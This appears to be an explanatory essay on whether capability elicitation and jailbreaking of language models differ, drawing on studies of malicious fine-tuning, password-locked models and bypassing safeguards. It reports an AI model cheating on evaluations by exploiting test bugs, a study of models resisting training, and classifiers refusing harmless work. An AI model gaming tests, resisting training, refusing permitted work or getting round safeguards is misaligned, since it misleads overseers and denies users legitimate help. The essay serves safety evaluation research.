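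Three statistical factors also accounted for 89% of the variation in the attacks' success across the models, which Che and colleagues take as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. If so, an evaluator can learn something about one method by testing another. However, all 65 models were versions of the same small model, and the tampering results predicted the private attack less well than they predicted the published ones.

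Fine-tuning also has to produce a model that is both compliant and capable. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), on defences against malicious fine-tuning, assumes an attacker who wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable. The defender can therefore succeed by preventing either, since a model that agrees to everything but can no longer write coherently is of no use to the attacker.

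*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, searching for the most effective settings for each pairing of attack and model. It counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Every model had at least one serious failure, with a worst result above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. This included five models that researchers had trained to resist tampering.

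Without the rule, some of the results would have been misleading. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B only to maximize its harmfulness score, its accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. Its harmfulness score made it look very dangerous, but it had lost most of the ability that would make its compliance useful. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but a few preliminary runs on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

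### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI used this kind of test in deciding whether to release its gpt-oss models. Before the company published the models' parameters, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the more capable one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget, but could not build an equivalent model from scratch. They trained the model with OpenAI's most effective internal methods, which most attackers would lack. Redwood Research's bounding argument requires this kind of advantage over the attacker.

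One part of the training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to near zero while preserving general ability. The other part aimed to make the model more skilled in biology, by training it with a web browser and specialist data, and in cybersecurity, by training it on 264 hacking exercises in which it could run commands. The team also tried scaffolding and repeated sampling.

In biology, both parts made a difference. On a test that required long written answers, the release version scored zero because it refused, while the maliciously trained version beat the human expert baseline. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In the cybersecurity tests, the original model never refused, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on hacking exercises changed its score by less than the margin of error, and none of the additional methods added more than four percentage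 points. Most of the remaining failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools.

To estimate how much the release would add to existing dangers, Wallace and colleagues compared the result with OpenAI's o3, which was available only through the company's own services, and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). For biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3. In the formula, this sets the pass rate to 100% and the tax to zero. Other models also refused questions on the long-answer test, so the OpenAI team used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers, as a routine step in measuring capability.

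The maliciously trained gpt-oss scored below o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. In outside biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same. gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but not by much. On most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model performed about as well as gpt-oss did before the malicious training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and they write that the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

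The comparison with the other open-weight models was uneven because only gpt-oss received the malicious training. This probably made the release look riskier relative to its rivals than it was, which is the safer error. However, the study may have underestimated the absolute worst case. Its training data were limited and its scaffolding was simple, so a determined attacker might have gone further. The study also acknowledges that comparing each release with what already exists could miss a series of small steps that together reach a dangerous level.

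Other developers of open-weight models have since taken up the idea. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., November 2026) proposes that worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning should be a necessary step before an open-weight release. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

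### Papers that use both words

Because the methods overlap so much, some researchers have combined the vocabularies. Che and colleagues classify their 11 methods as capability elicitation, call them attacks, and set them against defences that they describe as capability suppression. The automated red teamer in *FUSE* applies "elicitation strategies" to models that are supposed to refuse. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) use the term "elicitation attacks" for fine-tuning an open-weight model on another model's harmless answers.

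The same experiment can also have different names in different papers. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies whether a model could resist training by avoiding the behavior that the training would reward. It recreates the biology part of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning but calls the procedure capability elicitation. The new name fits because here the model is the possible adversary, and the people training it are trying to find out what it can do.

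Russinovich and colleagues treat jailbreaking as one form of "adversarial elicitation", their term for any method that exposes hazardous capabilities, whether through prompts, longer interactions or combinations of several models. The broader term also covers cases in which a model answers a series of individually acceptable questions and someone assembles the answers into something harmful.

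## Where the capability resides

If a user assembles something harmful from a series of acceptable answers, the harmful ability may belong to the user as much as to the model. The terms "elicitation" and "jailbreak" tend to exclude this possibility because both imply that the ability was already in the model.

Whether this is true affects how much risk a model poses. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability a model already has, but that teaching it a new one takes much more information. Ordinary testing cannot always distinguish these cases, because a model with a latent ability can score the same as one without it.

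### Three accounts of an ability

According to the storage account, the model already contains the ability, and a prompt or further training releases it. The role-play that got ChatGPT to explain lock-picking fits this account because the prompt contained no information about locks. The superficial alignment hypothesis, a general version of this view, holds that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which formats to use with people.

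On the addition account, the prompt or the training supplies part of the ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* gives an example from translation. Telling a model to imitate a professional translator adds no French, but including a French-English dictionary in the prompt does, so a good score with the dictionary would be poor evidence of how much French the model knew. The paper therefore distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a particular kind of prompt, and possesses it if some "reasonable" prompt would bring out good answers. A prompt is not reasonable if it effectively provides the ability itself.

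On the system account, the ability belongs to the combination of model, safeguards, tools and user. Customers deal with this combination, and changing any part of it can change what they are able to do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards, so they have the same abilities on the storage account but different ones on the system account.

### The glass in foam

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about fragility. A fragile glass is one that would break easily if dropped. If the glass is packed in thick foam, it will survive the fall, but it is still fragile because the foam has not changed the glass. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a property that shows only in certain circumstances, and say that the foam masks it.

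The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply this idea to language models. They imagine a content filter that stops every harmful answer of some kind before it reaches the user. The model and the filter together lack the ability to give such answers. The model alone keeps a general ability to give them, which the filter masks, and lacks only the ability specific to that deployment. The storage and system accounts can therefore both be correct, as long as they describe different things.

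A classifier on a developer's server is much like the foam around the glass, because the developer can switch it off without changing any of the model's parameters. Refusal training changes the parameters themselves, so it is more like treating the glass than packing it, and some treatments do make glass less fragile.

Harding and Sharadin nevertheless think that refusal training leaves most abilities intact. It changes the parameters very little compared with the earlier training, and the usual algorithms penalize large departures from the model's previous behavior. A little more training can undo it, even unintentionally, and suitable prompts get around it. These observations concern the methods used in 2024, so they don't prove that refusal training could never remove an ability. The low jailbreak tax on Anthropic's most capable models is newer evidence for the same conclusion, since a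 model that had lost an ability could not perform almost normally when jailbroken.

### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

In Harding and Sharadin's view, refusal training does change how often a model attempts a task. To make this precise, they need a definition of ability that distinguishes refusing a task from trying it and failing.

Most machine learning researchers probably define a model as able to do a task if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds. The conditions include the prompt, the tools and the method for choosing each word of the output. By this definition, a model can have an ability that it fails to show in a particular test. Cognitive scientists call the ability competence and its expression on a given occasion performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs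 because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a language model may fail to answer in the required format even though the probabilities it gives to the possible answers show that it has the competence.

However, this first definition also counts accidental successes. A model that has memorized the answers to a test will reliably pass it without having the skill that the test is supposed to measure. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. Their definition, for a given way of testing a task, is:

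A model M is able to do task φ if and only if, under some set of background conditions B, M reliably succeeds at φ across the test questions when its output is best explained by its being directed at φ.

They call an output that meets the "if" clause a case of the model "trying", without claiming that models have intentions. Under the behavioral test they propose, the output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer every question with "57" and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but the model will still answer 57 if 23 becomes 24. Obedience to the instruction therefore explains the output better than addition does.

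On this analysis, a refusal is not an attempt, so it is not evidence that the model lacks the ability. This gives a philosophical basis to METR's guidelines, which count ethical refusals as spurious failures. The definition also distinguishes worked examples, which can get a model to attempt the right task, from step-by-step reasoning, which makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from a model that attempts only a narrow range of the questions. If a model refuses 95 of 100 questions and answers the other five correctly, a tester has learned little about whether it could answer the 95.

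The test for trying can also help when the prompt contains a dictionary. A tester could change the entry for *chien* from "dog" to "cat" and ask for a translation. If the model answers "cat", it is copying from the prompt, and the prompt supplied the ability. If it still answers "dog", the French was probably in the model. Evaluators could test any prompt that contains a lot of subject matter in the same way, by changing a fact in it and checking whether the answer changes.

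### A model that never tries

The definition might count a model as able to do a harmful task even if its refusal training works so perfectly that no prompt gets it to attempt the task, because the model might succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin accept that most people would say the training had removed the ability. Philosophers raised this objection to conditional accounts of human ability in the 1960s.

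One reply is to change what the person or model has to try. On the revised version, someone is able to do a thing if some action practically available to her would typically result in her doing it. A nervous dancer who stumbles whenever she tries to dance might still be able to dance, if she can do it by trying to follow the music. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how available an action is by the probability that the model produces text that counts as performing it. A perfectly refusing model would give all such text a probability near zero, so by this measure it would lack the ability. Philosophers still disagree about whether the revision saves the conditional analysis for people.

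The revision gives an odd result for models that can be retrained. Harding and Sharadin treat a retrained model as a new model, but they also say that if it needed very little retraining, this is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. A model that always refuses a harmful task might perform it after only an hour of retraining. This would suggest that the original model had the ability, while the revised definition would imply that it did not.

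Which answer is more useful depends on who has the parameters. If the model stays on the developer's servers and customers can't fine-tune it, a perfect refusal protects the public as well as a lack of ability would. If the parameters are public, the same refusal protects almost nobody. Che and colleagues studied an unlearned model that comes close to perfect refusal, since they could restore its knowledge of hazardous biology by tampering but hardly at all by prompting.

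### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has revealed an ability or added it, because nobody knows for certain what the model could do before. In 2024, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models. The experiments are old and used small models, mostly with 7 billion parameters, but they are still a clear test of the storage account.

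Each locked model imitated a much weaker model when its prompt lacked the password. In the coding experiments, the weaker model had 1 billion parameters. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models, still without the password, and measured how much of the hidden performance came back. The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

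*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* reports that on tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each short answer carries less information. Four demonstrations are too few to teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the skill.

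The spread of unlocking to other subjects also fits the storage account. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, usually even when each area had a different password. Training on the weaker model's bad answers still raised performance slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers could hardly have taught the locked model to outperform the weaker one, so the training probably just disturbed the lock.

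Fine-tuning didn't always restore the locked model's full performance. When the demonstrations came from a mediocre model, the locked model learned to outperform that model but usually did not reach the level it had with the password, no matter how many demonstrations it received. When the task was explaining mistakes in code, it fell well short of that level even after training on high-quality reference answers.

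The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining mistakes, as long as the model's locked behavior was good enough. In mathematics, it did worse when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because it then produced too few correct solutions to reward. When the locked model produced only random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

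### Why a hidden ability may differ from a natural one

A password lock is a simple switch, but a model might fail to show a natural ability for more complicated reasons that vary with the context, and a few demonstrations might not overcome all of them. The researchers had also trained their models to do well at the chosen tasks before or while locking them, which may have made the hidden skill easier to elicit than an ability picked up incidentally in pretraining.

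The locks may have been weak, since the researchers added most of them by fine-tuning, which often makes only superficial changes. To check this, they trained some tiny models, with 18 million parameters, that had a lock from the beginning. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning, but still only a small number of demonstrations. However, the task was artificial and consisted of applying simple functions to short rows of digits.

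The researchers could also enter the password and measure the model's best performance, so they knew when fine-tuning had fully recovered it. Evaluators have no such password for an ordinary model, so when its score levels off during fine-tuning, they don't know whether the model has reached its limit or a better method would raise the score further.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* calls a capability hidden from a person if that person does not know a prompt that brings it out. Whether a capability is hidden therefore depends on what that person knows as well as on the model. For example, a capability can be hidden from a company's auditors while a few hobbyists use it every day.

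### From finding an ability to creating one

With enough data, a developer can train a model to do something it could not do before. There may be no sharp line between finding an ability and creating it, because a model can have an ability to a degree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), on whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning skills, treats capability as a probability of success. Some problems are practically impossible for a model, it solves others reliably, and many lie in between.

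Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one correct solution. If reinforcement learning then raises the success rate to 90%, one researcher could say that the training brought out an existing ability, and another that it created a reliable ability, because the earlier successes were only luck. They would disagree only about how often a model must succeed to count as capable.

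It helps to ask how much information someone had to add. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task, at a chosen level of performance, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. They compare this with the shortest program that reaches the same level when it can also use the model:

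information in the model about the task = shortest program without the model − shortest program with the model

The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or changes to the parameters, so measuring its size puts prompting and fine-tuning on one scale. In tests on school mathematics, the pretrained models initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest one, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program that small can't teach arithmetic and English to a model that has learned neither. With a smaller model, Olmo3-7B, Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached at most 67.6% after pretraining, but only 1.1% when they started from random parameters.

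These results support the storage account, with some qualification. Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics, so some of the ability was harder to reach. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that post-training makes existing abilities much easier to reach. They note that the post-training data included the training problems for these tasks, which could explain part of the effect.

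Nobody can calculate the difference in this formula directly, because nobody can find the shortest program that does the task without a model. A program's length is also a poor guide to how hard it is to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, but a red team may spend weeks looking for a jailbreak that fits in a few lines. An ability can therefore take very little information to elicit and still be out of reach for most attackers, at least until someone publishes the jailbreak.

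### A test that evaluators could use

Donoway and colleagues offer a measure that researchers can calculate from ordinary training records. Before the model trains on each example, they record how badly it predicts the correct answer, in bits. They add up these costs and subtract what the finished model would need to predict the same number of new examples:

excess description length = total cost of the training answers at first sight − number of examples × finished model's average cost on new answers

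The result estimates how much generally useful information the model absorbed from training. Suppose the model trains on 20 examples whose answers take 50 bits in total to encode when it first sees them, and the finished model needs 1 bit for each new answer. Twenty new answers would then take 20 bits, so the estimate is 50 − 20 = 30 bits. If the model had only memorized random answers, it would be no better at new examples, and the estimate would be close to zero.

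A single example can be enough to elicit a skill the model already has. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could correctly reply "4" or "a simple addition problem". One example shows it which kind of reply the trainer wants, without teaching it any arithmetic. Training may also need to change very few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gain from full fine-tuning.

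Each additional example contributes less than the last when training only brings out an existing ability. The contribution per example may rise at first when training teaches a new skill, because the model has to learn several parts of the skill before it can use them together. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to several families of models, found that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform about as well.

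The most convincing evidence comes from changing what a model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching models a relevant skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, reduced the information needed for the later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The later task was the same, so the difference came from the skill the models already had.

An evaluator could turn this into a test by training two models on the same task: the model in question and a comparison model known to lack the ability. Ideally, the comparison model would be a version of the same model whose pretraining left out the subject. Both would use the same training method and train until they reached the same score. The figures here are invented:

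| | Examples needed | Cost at first sight | Finished model's cost on as many new answers | Information absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in question | 20 | 50 bits | 20 bits | 30 bits |
| Comparison model | 4,000 | 7,000 bits | 4,000 bits | 3,000 bits |

The comparison model had to absorb 100 times as much information, so the evaluator could reasonably say that training had mostly brought out an ability the first model already had. If the first model had absorbed 1,500 bits, half as much as the comparison model, training would have supplied a large part of the ability. No particular ratio separates eliciting an ability from supplying it, so a report should give the ratio and not just the word "elicited".

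The evaluator should score the answers and not their format, since a model can learn a new format quickly whether or not it has the skill. The comparison model needs to be about as capable as the first model in other ways. If it is worse at everything, it will need more data for reasons unrelated to the skill, and the ratio will be too high. For dangerous subjects, evaluators would probably have to use harmless tasks that require similar skills.

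Donoway and colleagues have developed the measure only for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from correct answers, and the result depends on the training algorithm, so it does not yet cover reinforcement learning. It doesn't cover tools either, but the same kind of comparison is possible. If a weak model with a calculator does as well as a strong model with one, most of the capability probably comes from the calculator.

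An evaluator who only wants to know the worst case doesn't need this test. In OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, for example, a dangerous ability counts whether the training revealed it or created it. The test is more useful for estimating how many people could get the same ability from the model, since almost anyone could collect a few examples but not thousands of expert demonstrations.

### When the ability comes from two models

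All this assumes there is one model to examine. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that a weaker open model, with help from a stronger safeguarded one, closed about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between itself and an unrestricted frontier model. If the open model had scored 20 points alone and the unrestricted one 70, the help would have raised the open model's score to 40.

In their slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues explain the result by separating willingness from capability. The open model is highly willing to help with harmful tasks but has weak capabilities. The safeguarded model has strong capabilities but helps with such tasks only if someone jailbreaks it. Kaunismaa and colleagues rate the trained open model high on willingness and strong on capability, although "strong" overstates its capability because 60% of the gap remains.

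Under the storage account, it is hard to say whose capability this is. The open model already complied with requests, so removing refusals can't explain its improvement. The stronger model had the knowledge, but its safeguards did not fail in the usual sense, because nobody needed a harmful answer from it. The addition account fits better, since the open model improved through training that drew on the stronger one. The name "elicitation attack" could mean that the method draws out the open model's latent ability or that it uses the stronger model's knowledge. The 40% figure is compatible with both. Researchers could test between them by comparing how much training the open model needed with how much of the same training a model without the relevant background would need.

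On the system account, the ability first belonged to the person who combined the models. Harding and Sharadin distinguish between what a model can do and what a user can do with it. They note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that could not create it alone. A developer that tests its own model in isolation could miss such abilities, however good its elicitation. Once the training is over, however, the open model has the ability without the stronger one, and anyone with a copy of its parameters can use it.

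## Whether method, barrier, purpose or permission separates the two

Suppose four people ask the same public chatbot the same hazardous biology question. The chatbot refuses each of them twice, then gives each the same detailed answer after they reword the request in the same way, so the four transcripts are identical. The first person is an evaluator under contract to the developer. The second is a bug-bounty hunter, whom the developer will pay for reporting a way past its safeguards. The third is an academic who studies safeguards, even though the terms of use forbid attempts to bypass them. The fourth is a criminal who wants to use the answer to hurt people.

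Many people would say the evaluator elicited a capability, the bounty hunter and the academic found a jailbreak, and the criminal attacked the model. If these labels are right, the difference must come from something outside the transcripts, such as why each person asked, what they did with the answer, or whether they had permission.

The thought experiment gives all four people the same method and the same safeguard, so it can't show whether those matter in other cases. Real evaluators may use different methods or face no safeguard at all. There are five candidates for what makes an act a jailbreak and not just elicitation:

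- Method: the person uses a technique that attackers use, such as role framing or disguised text.
- Barrier: the person gets an answer that a safeguard was there to stop.
- Purpose: the person wants to use the answer for harm, and not to learn what the model can do.
- Output: the answer, or the way of getting it, reaches someone who is likely to use it for harm.
- Permission: nobody entitled to allow the attempt has allowed it.

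A criterion is necessary if every jailbreak meets it, and sufficient if every act that meets it is a jailbreak. None of the five criteria is both necessary and sufficient, although the barrier comes close.

### Method and barrier

Brown and colleagues used essentially the same automated procedure on very different subjects, which makes their experiment a good test of the method criterion. One language model studied another model's answers, proposed a pattern behind the mistakes and wrote new questions to check it. On legal reasoning, the procedure revealed that OpenAI's o3-mini had trouble with questions containing many hypotheticals. On a benchmark of harmful requests, it found ways to make models comply. It also got models to write targeted harassment of people from a set of 300 invented personas. Nobody would call the legal questions a jailbreak, so using this method isn't enough to make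 something a jailbreak.

A jailbreak does not require any particular method either. If someone got past a safeguard in a way nobody had tried before, the developer would still call it a jailbreak.

Developers' definitions depend on the barrier. Anthropic defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards and unblock behavior the company wants to prevent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines them as "adversarial prompts designed to circumvent model refusal training and elicit harmful assistance", using the verb "elicit" for jailbreaking itself. Neither definition mentions who writes the prompt or whether that person has permission. Under both definitions, all four people in the thought experiment jailbroke the model, including the evaluator.

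OpenAI also applies the word "jailbreak" to its own work. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 models, and it planned to continue automated red teaming after release.

By these definitions, a jailbreak has to get past a safeguard, but that isn't quite enough, because both companies also require the result to be harmful or unwanted. A prompt that gets past a refusal and produces a harmless answer is a borderline case.

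### When there is no safeguard to cross

The best argument for distinguishing elicitation from jailbreaking is that the evaluator in the thought experiment is unusual. An evaluator with a helpful-only model has few refusals to overcome and no reason to disguise a request, so the transcript would contain a plain question and an answer, without the refusals and bypass in the criminal's transcript. If most evaluators work this way, the two practices differ in method as well as purpose.

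METR (2026) had this kind of access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, its term for a helpful-only model, and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. METR wanted to find the length of software task that the model could complete half the time, with length measured as the time a skilled person needs.

METR's main difficulty was that the model cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the tasks disallowed. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considered neither figure robust. Unlike a jailbreaker, who has to get the model to answer at all, METR had plenty of results and had to decide which ones were legitimate.

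SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested GPT-6 Astra with access to a helpful-only version, an ordinary pre-release version and two versions with safeguards. OpenAI says in the model's system card that the capability tests ran with the safeguard classifiers off, to elicit as much of the model's ability as possible. SecureBio didn't have to bypass the classifiers because OpenAI had turned them off.

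These cases show that elicitation doesn't require crossing a safeguard, and that much of the most important work never does. Elicitation and jailbreaking can still overlap, because some evaluators lack this access and others are testing the safeguards themselves.

### Evaluators who have to get past refusals

Some evaluators can't test a model until it is on sale. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that these evaluators can't measure the model reliably, because the commercial product's guardrails may hide how capable it is.

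Evaluators can sometimes adjust a score for refusals instead of overcoming them. OpenAI does this on a 60-question multiple-choice test of the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, partly because it refused many of the questions or answered them incompletely. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give about 86% here. The threshold for concern is 80%, so whether the model crossed it depends on how evaluators count answers it never fully gave.

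Correcting a score for refusals works well if the model refuses only a few questions, but if it refuses all of them, its true score could be anything from 0 to 100%. An evaluator who has only the public version of the model must then get past the refusals or give up on the measurement.

Jin and colleagues define a dangerous capability as a model's ability to help an adversary who can only send it requests and read its replies. Under this definition, an evaluator can't measure the capability without trying to jailbreak the model. OpenAI was in a similar position when its researchers jailbroke other companies' models to compare them with gpt-oss.

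Testers still need to attack a safeguard to test it, even when the developer gives them better access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute helpful-only models, unreleased versions of the safeguards and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. The institute's team still looked for universal jailbreaks, and it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. If the team had used only the helpful-only models, it would have learned nothing about how well the safeguards worked.

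AISI itself calls such work attacks and jailbreaking. It reports that, of two models released six months apart, one took its experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. It also reports finding vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Journalists use similar language. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described four of the institute's experts as "tricking" a chatbot into giving instructions for a biological weapon.

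The helpful-only argument therefore holds for METR's tests but not for AISI's. One organization may do both kinds of work on the same model, as SecureBio could with its four versions of Astra.

### Purpose, output and permission

Purpose seems the obvious way to tell the evaluator from the criminal. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two aims for its work with developers, neither of which the criminal shares: to help governments understand AI's risks and to help companies strengthen their systems.

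However, a jailbreak does not require a harmful purpose. Many of the people who jailbroke ChatGPT in its first days were only curious, and a bounty hunter may care mostly about the money. Anthropic pays people to attack its safeguards because the attacks help it improve them, and it lists this bug-bounty programme among its protections against chemical and biological misuse, alongside classifiers and access controls.

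A harmful purpose isn't sufficient either. If a criminal planning harm asks a plain question and the model answers it, there was no jailbreak. Purpose is also hard to observe, since a developer that sees only the four transcripts can't know which person is the criminal. Jin and colleagues leave the user's intent out of their measurements because they measure a model's potential for harm, not the harm people do with it.

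What happens to the output is easier to check, at least afterwards. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can act on a user's behalf, and found two new vulnerabilities, which it combined with an attack on the AI agent. The full attack worked about half the time and could have let someone take control of the computer systems the agent was using. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A thief who found the same attack could have used it until somebody noticed.

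People call an attack a jailbreak as soon as it works, so the label doesn't depend on how anyone uses the output. The universal jailbreaks that AISI found for OpenAI would still have been jailbreaks if no one had ever reported them.

Permission doesn't decide the label either. AISI had OpenAI's permission, yet both organizations called the results jailbreaks. METR marks some of its public reports "No company involvement", including those on DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, but still describes that work as evaluation. These reports show that an evaluation needs no arrangement with the developer, though not that METR lacked permission, since anyone may download and run the DeepSeek models.

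Permission does not guarantee good conduct either. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. The evaluator would have permission to use the model and would bypass no safeguard, but would be wrong to use the access for anything other than the test. To be useful, permission therefore has to specify which uses it covers.

Permission can also affect how a tester arrives at a transcript. OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts while AISI was testing. By the end of that work, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have set off many warnings, and an ordinary user would probably have lost the account. In the thought experiment, the evaluator might have made several hundred failed attempts from one account before the final conversation. The criminal would have needed new accounts, unusual luck or a method someone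 else had already worked out. The developer's records of the earlier attempts might therefore differ, even though the four final transcripts would be identical.

### Three harder cases

The first harder case is a mistaken refusal. Anthropic acknowledged that a new classifier on Claude Fable 5 flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Suppose a programmer is refused help with a bug in her own code, rewords the question and then gets help. She has used an attacker's method and got past a safeguard, but few people would call this a jailbreak.

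Such refusals can be common. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a test by the benchmarking firm Vals AI on graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when an older Claude model retried the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. OpenAI also admits that its safeguards can get in the way of harmless work. It lets users of GPT-5.6 retry a prompt on a less capable model, so they can get around a refusal by a route that the company provides.

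The barrier criterion can exclude the programmer if it covers only answers that the safeguard was meant to stop. But Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. If her question was one of these, the classifier worked as intended and her rewording did bypass it. She has done nothing seriously wrong, but Anthropic may be unable to tell her apart from someone probing for a weakness based on the conversation alone.

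Fine-tuning an open-weight model raises a different difficulty, because it requires nobody's permission. Che and colleagues report that they could undo the best available methods for removing hazardous knowledge with at most 16 steps of fine-tuning. In October 2026, AISI announced a similar limitation in protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It found that the filtering was effective but would not necessarily withstand fine-tuning.

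A researcher who retrains such a model to measure its dangerous capabilities and a criminal who retrains it to use them may run the same program on the same data. Both remove the same safeguard, and neither needs permission. Only their purposes and what they do with the retrained model can distinguish them. Strictly, neither has jailbroken the model, because a jailbreak is a way of prompting, but the term is also used more loosely. Che and colleagues, for example, describe an earlier experiment as jailbreaking GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples.

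The remaining case is an evaluator who publishes a working method. In February 2026, AISI published an account of an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Publication can help developers repair a weakness and let other researchers check the result, but it can also save an attacker months of work. The criminal in the thought experiment, who lacked a way of finding the right wording, could copy it from a paper.

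Evaluators can reduce this danger by telling the developer first and leaving out details that an attacker would need. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre see bug bounties as a way to encourage responsible disclosure, but warn that sorting through the reports could take a lot of work. Keeping a method private still leaves some risk. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator's records of bypass strategies could help attackers if the records leaked.

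### Comparing the criteria

| Case | Attacker's method | Safeguard crossed | Purpose | What happens to the output | Permission | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted evaluator, public version | Yes | Yes | Measure or repair | Goes to the developer | Yes | Jailbreak, red teaming |
| Bug-bounty hunter | Yes | Yes | Earn a reward | Goes to the developer | Yes | Jailbreak |
| Academic acting against the terms | Yes | Yes | Research | Goes into a paper, perhaps without the method | No | Jailbreak, sometimes elicitation |
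| Criminal | Yes | Yes | Cause harm | Helps the criminal cause harm | No | Jailbreak, attack |
| Evaluator with a helpful-only model | Sometimes | No | Measure | Goes into a report | Yes | Elicitation |
| User who rewords an innocent request | Yes | Yes, perhaps by mistake | Ordinary work | Helps with ordinary work | Unclear | Usually neither |
| Researcher who fine-tunes an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Measure | Goes into a paper | Not needed | Elicitation, attack |
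| Criminal who fine-tunes an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Cause harm | Helps the criminal cause harm | Not needed | Attack |
| Evaluator who publishes a working method | Yes | Yes | Measure or warn | Anyone can use it | Yes for testing, perhaps not for publishing | Jailbreak |

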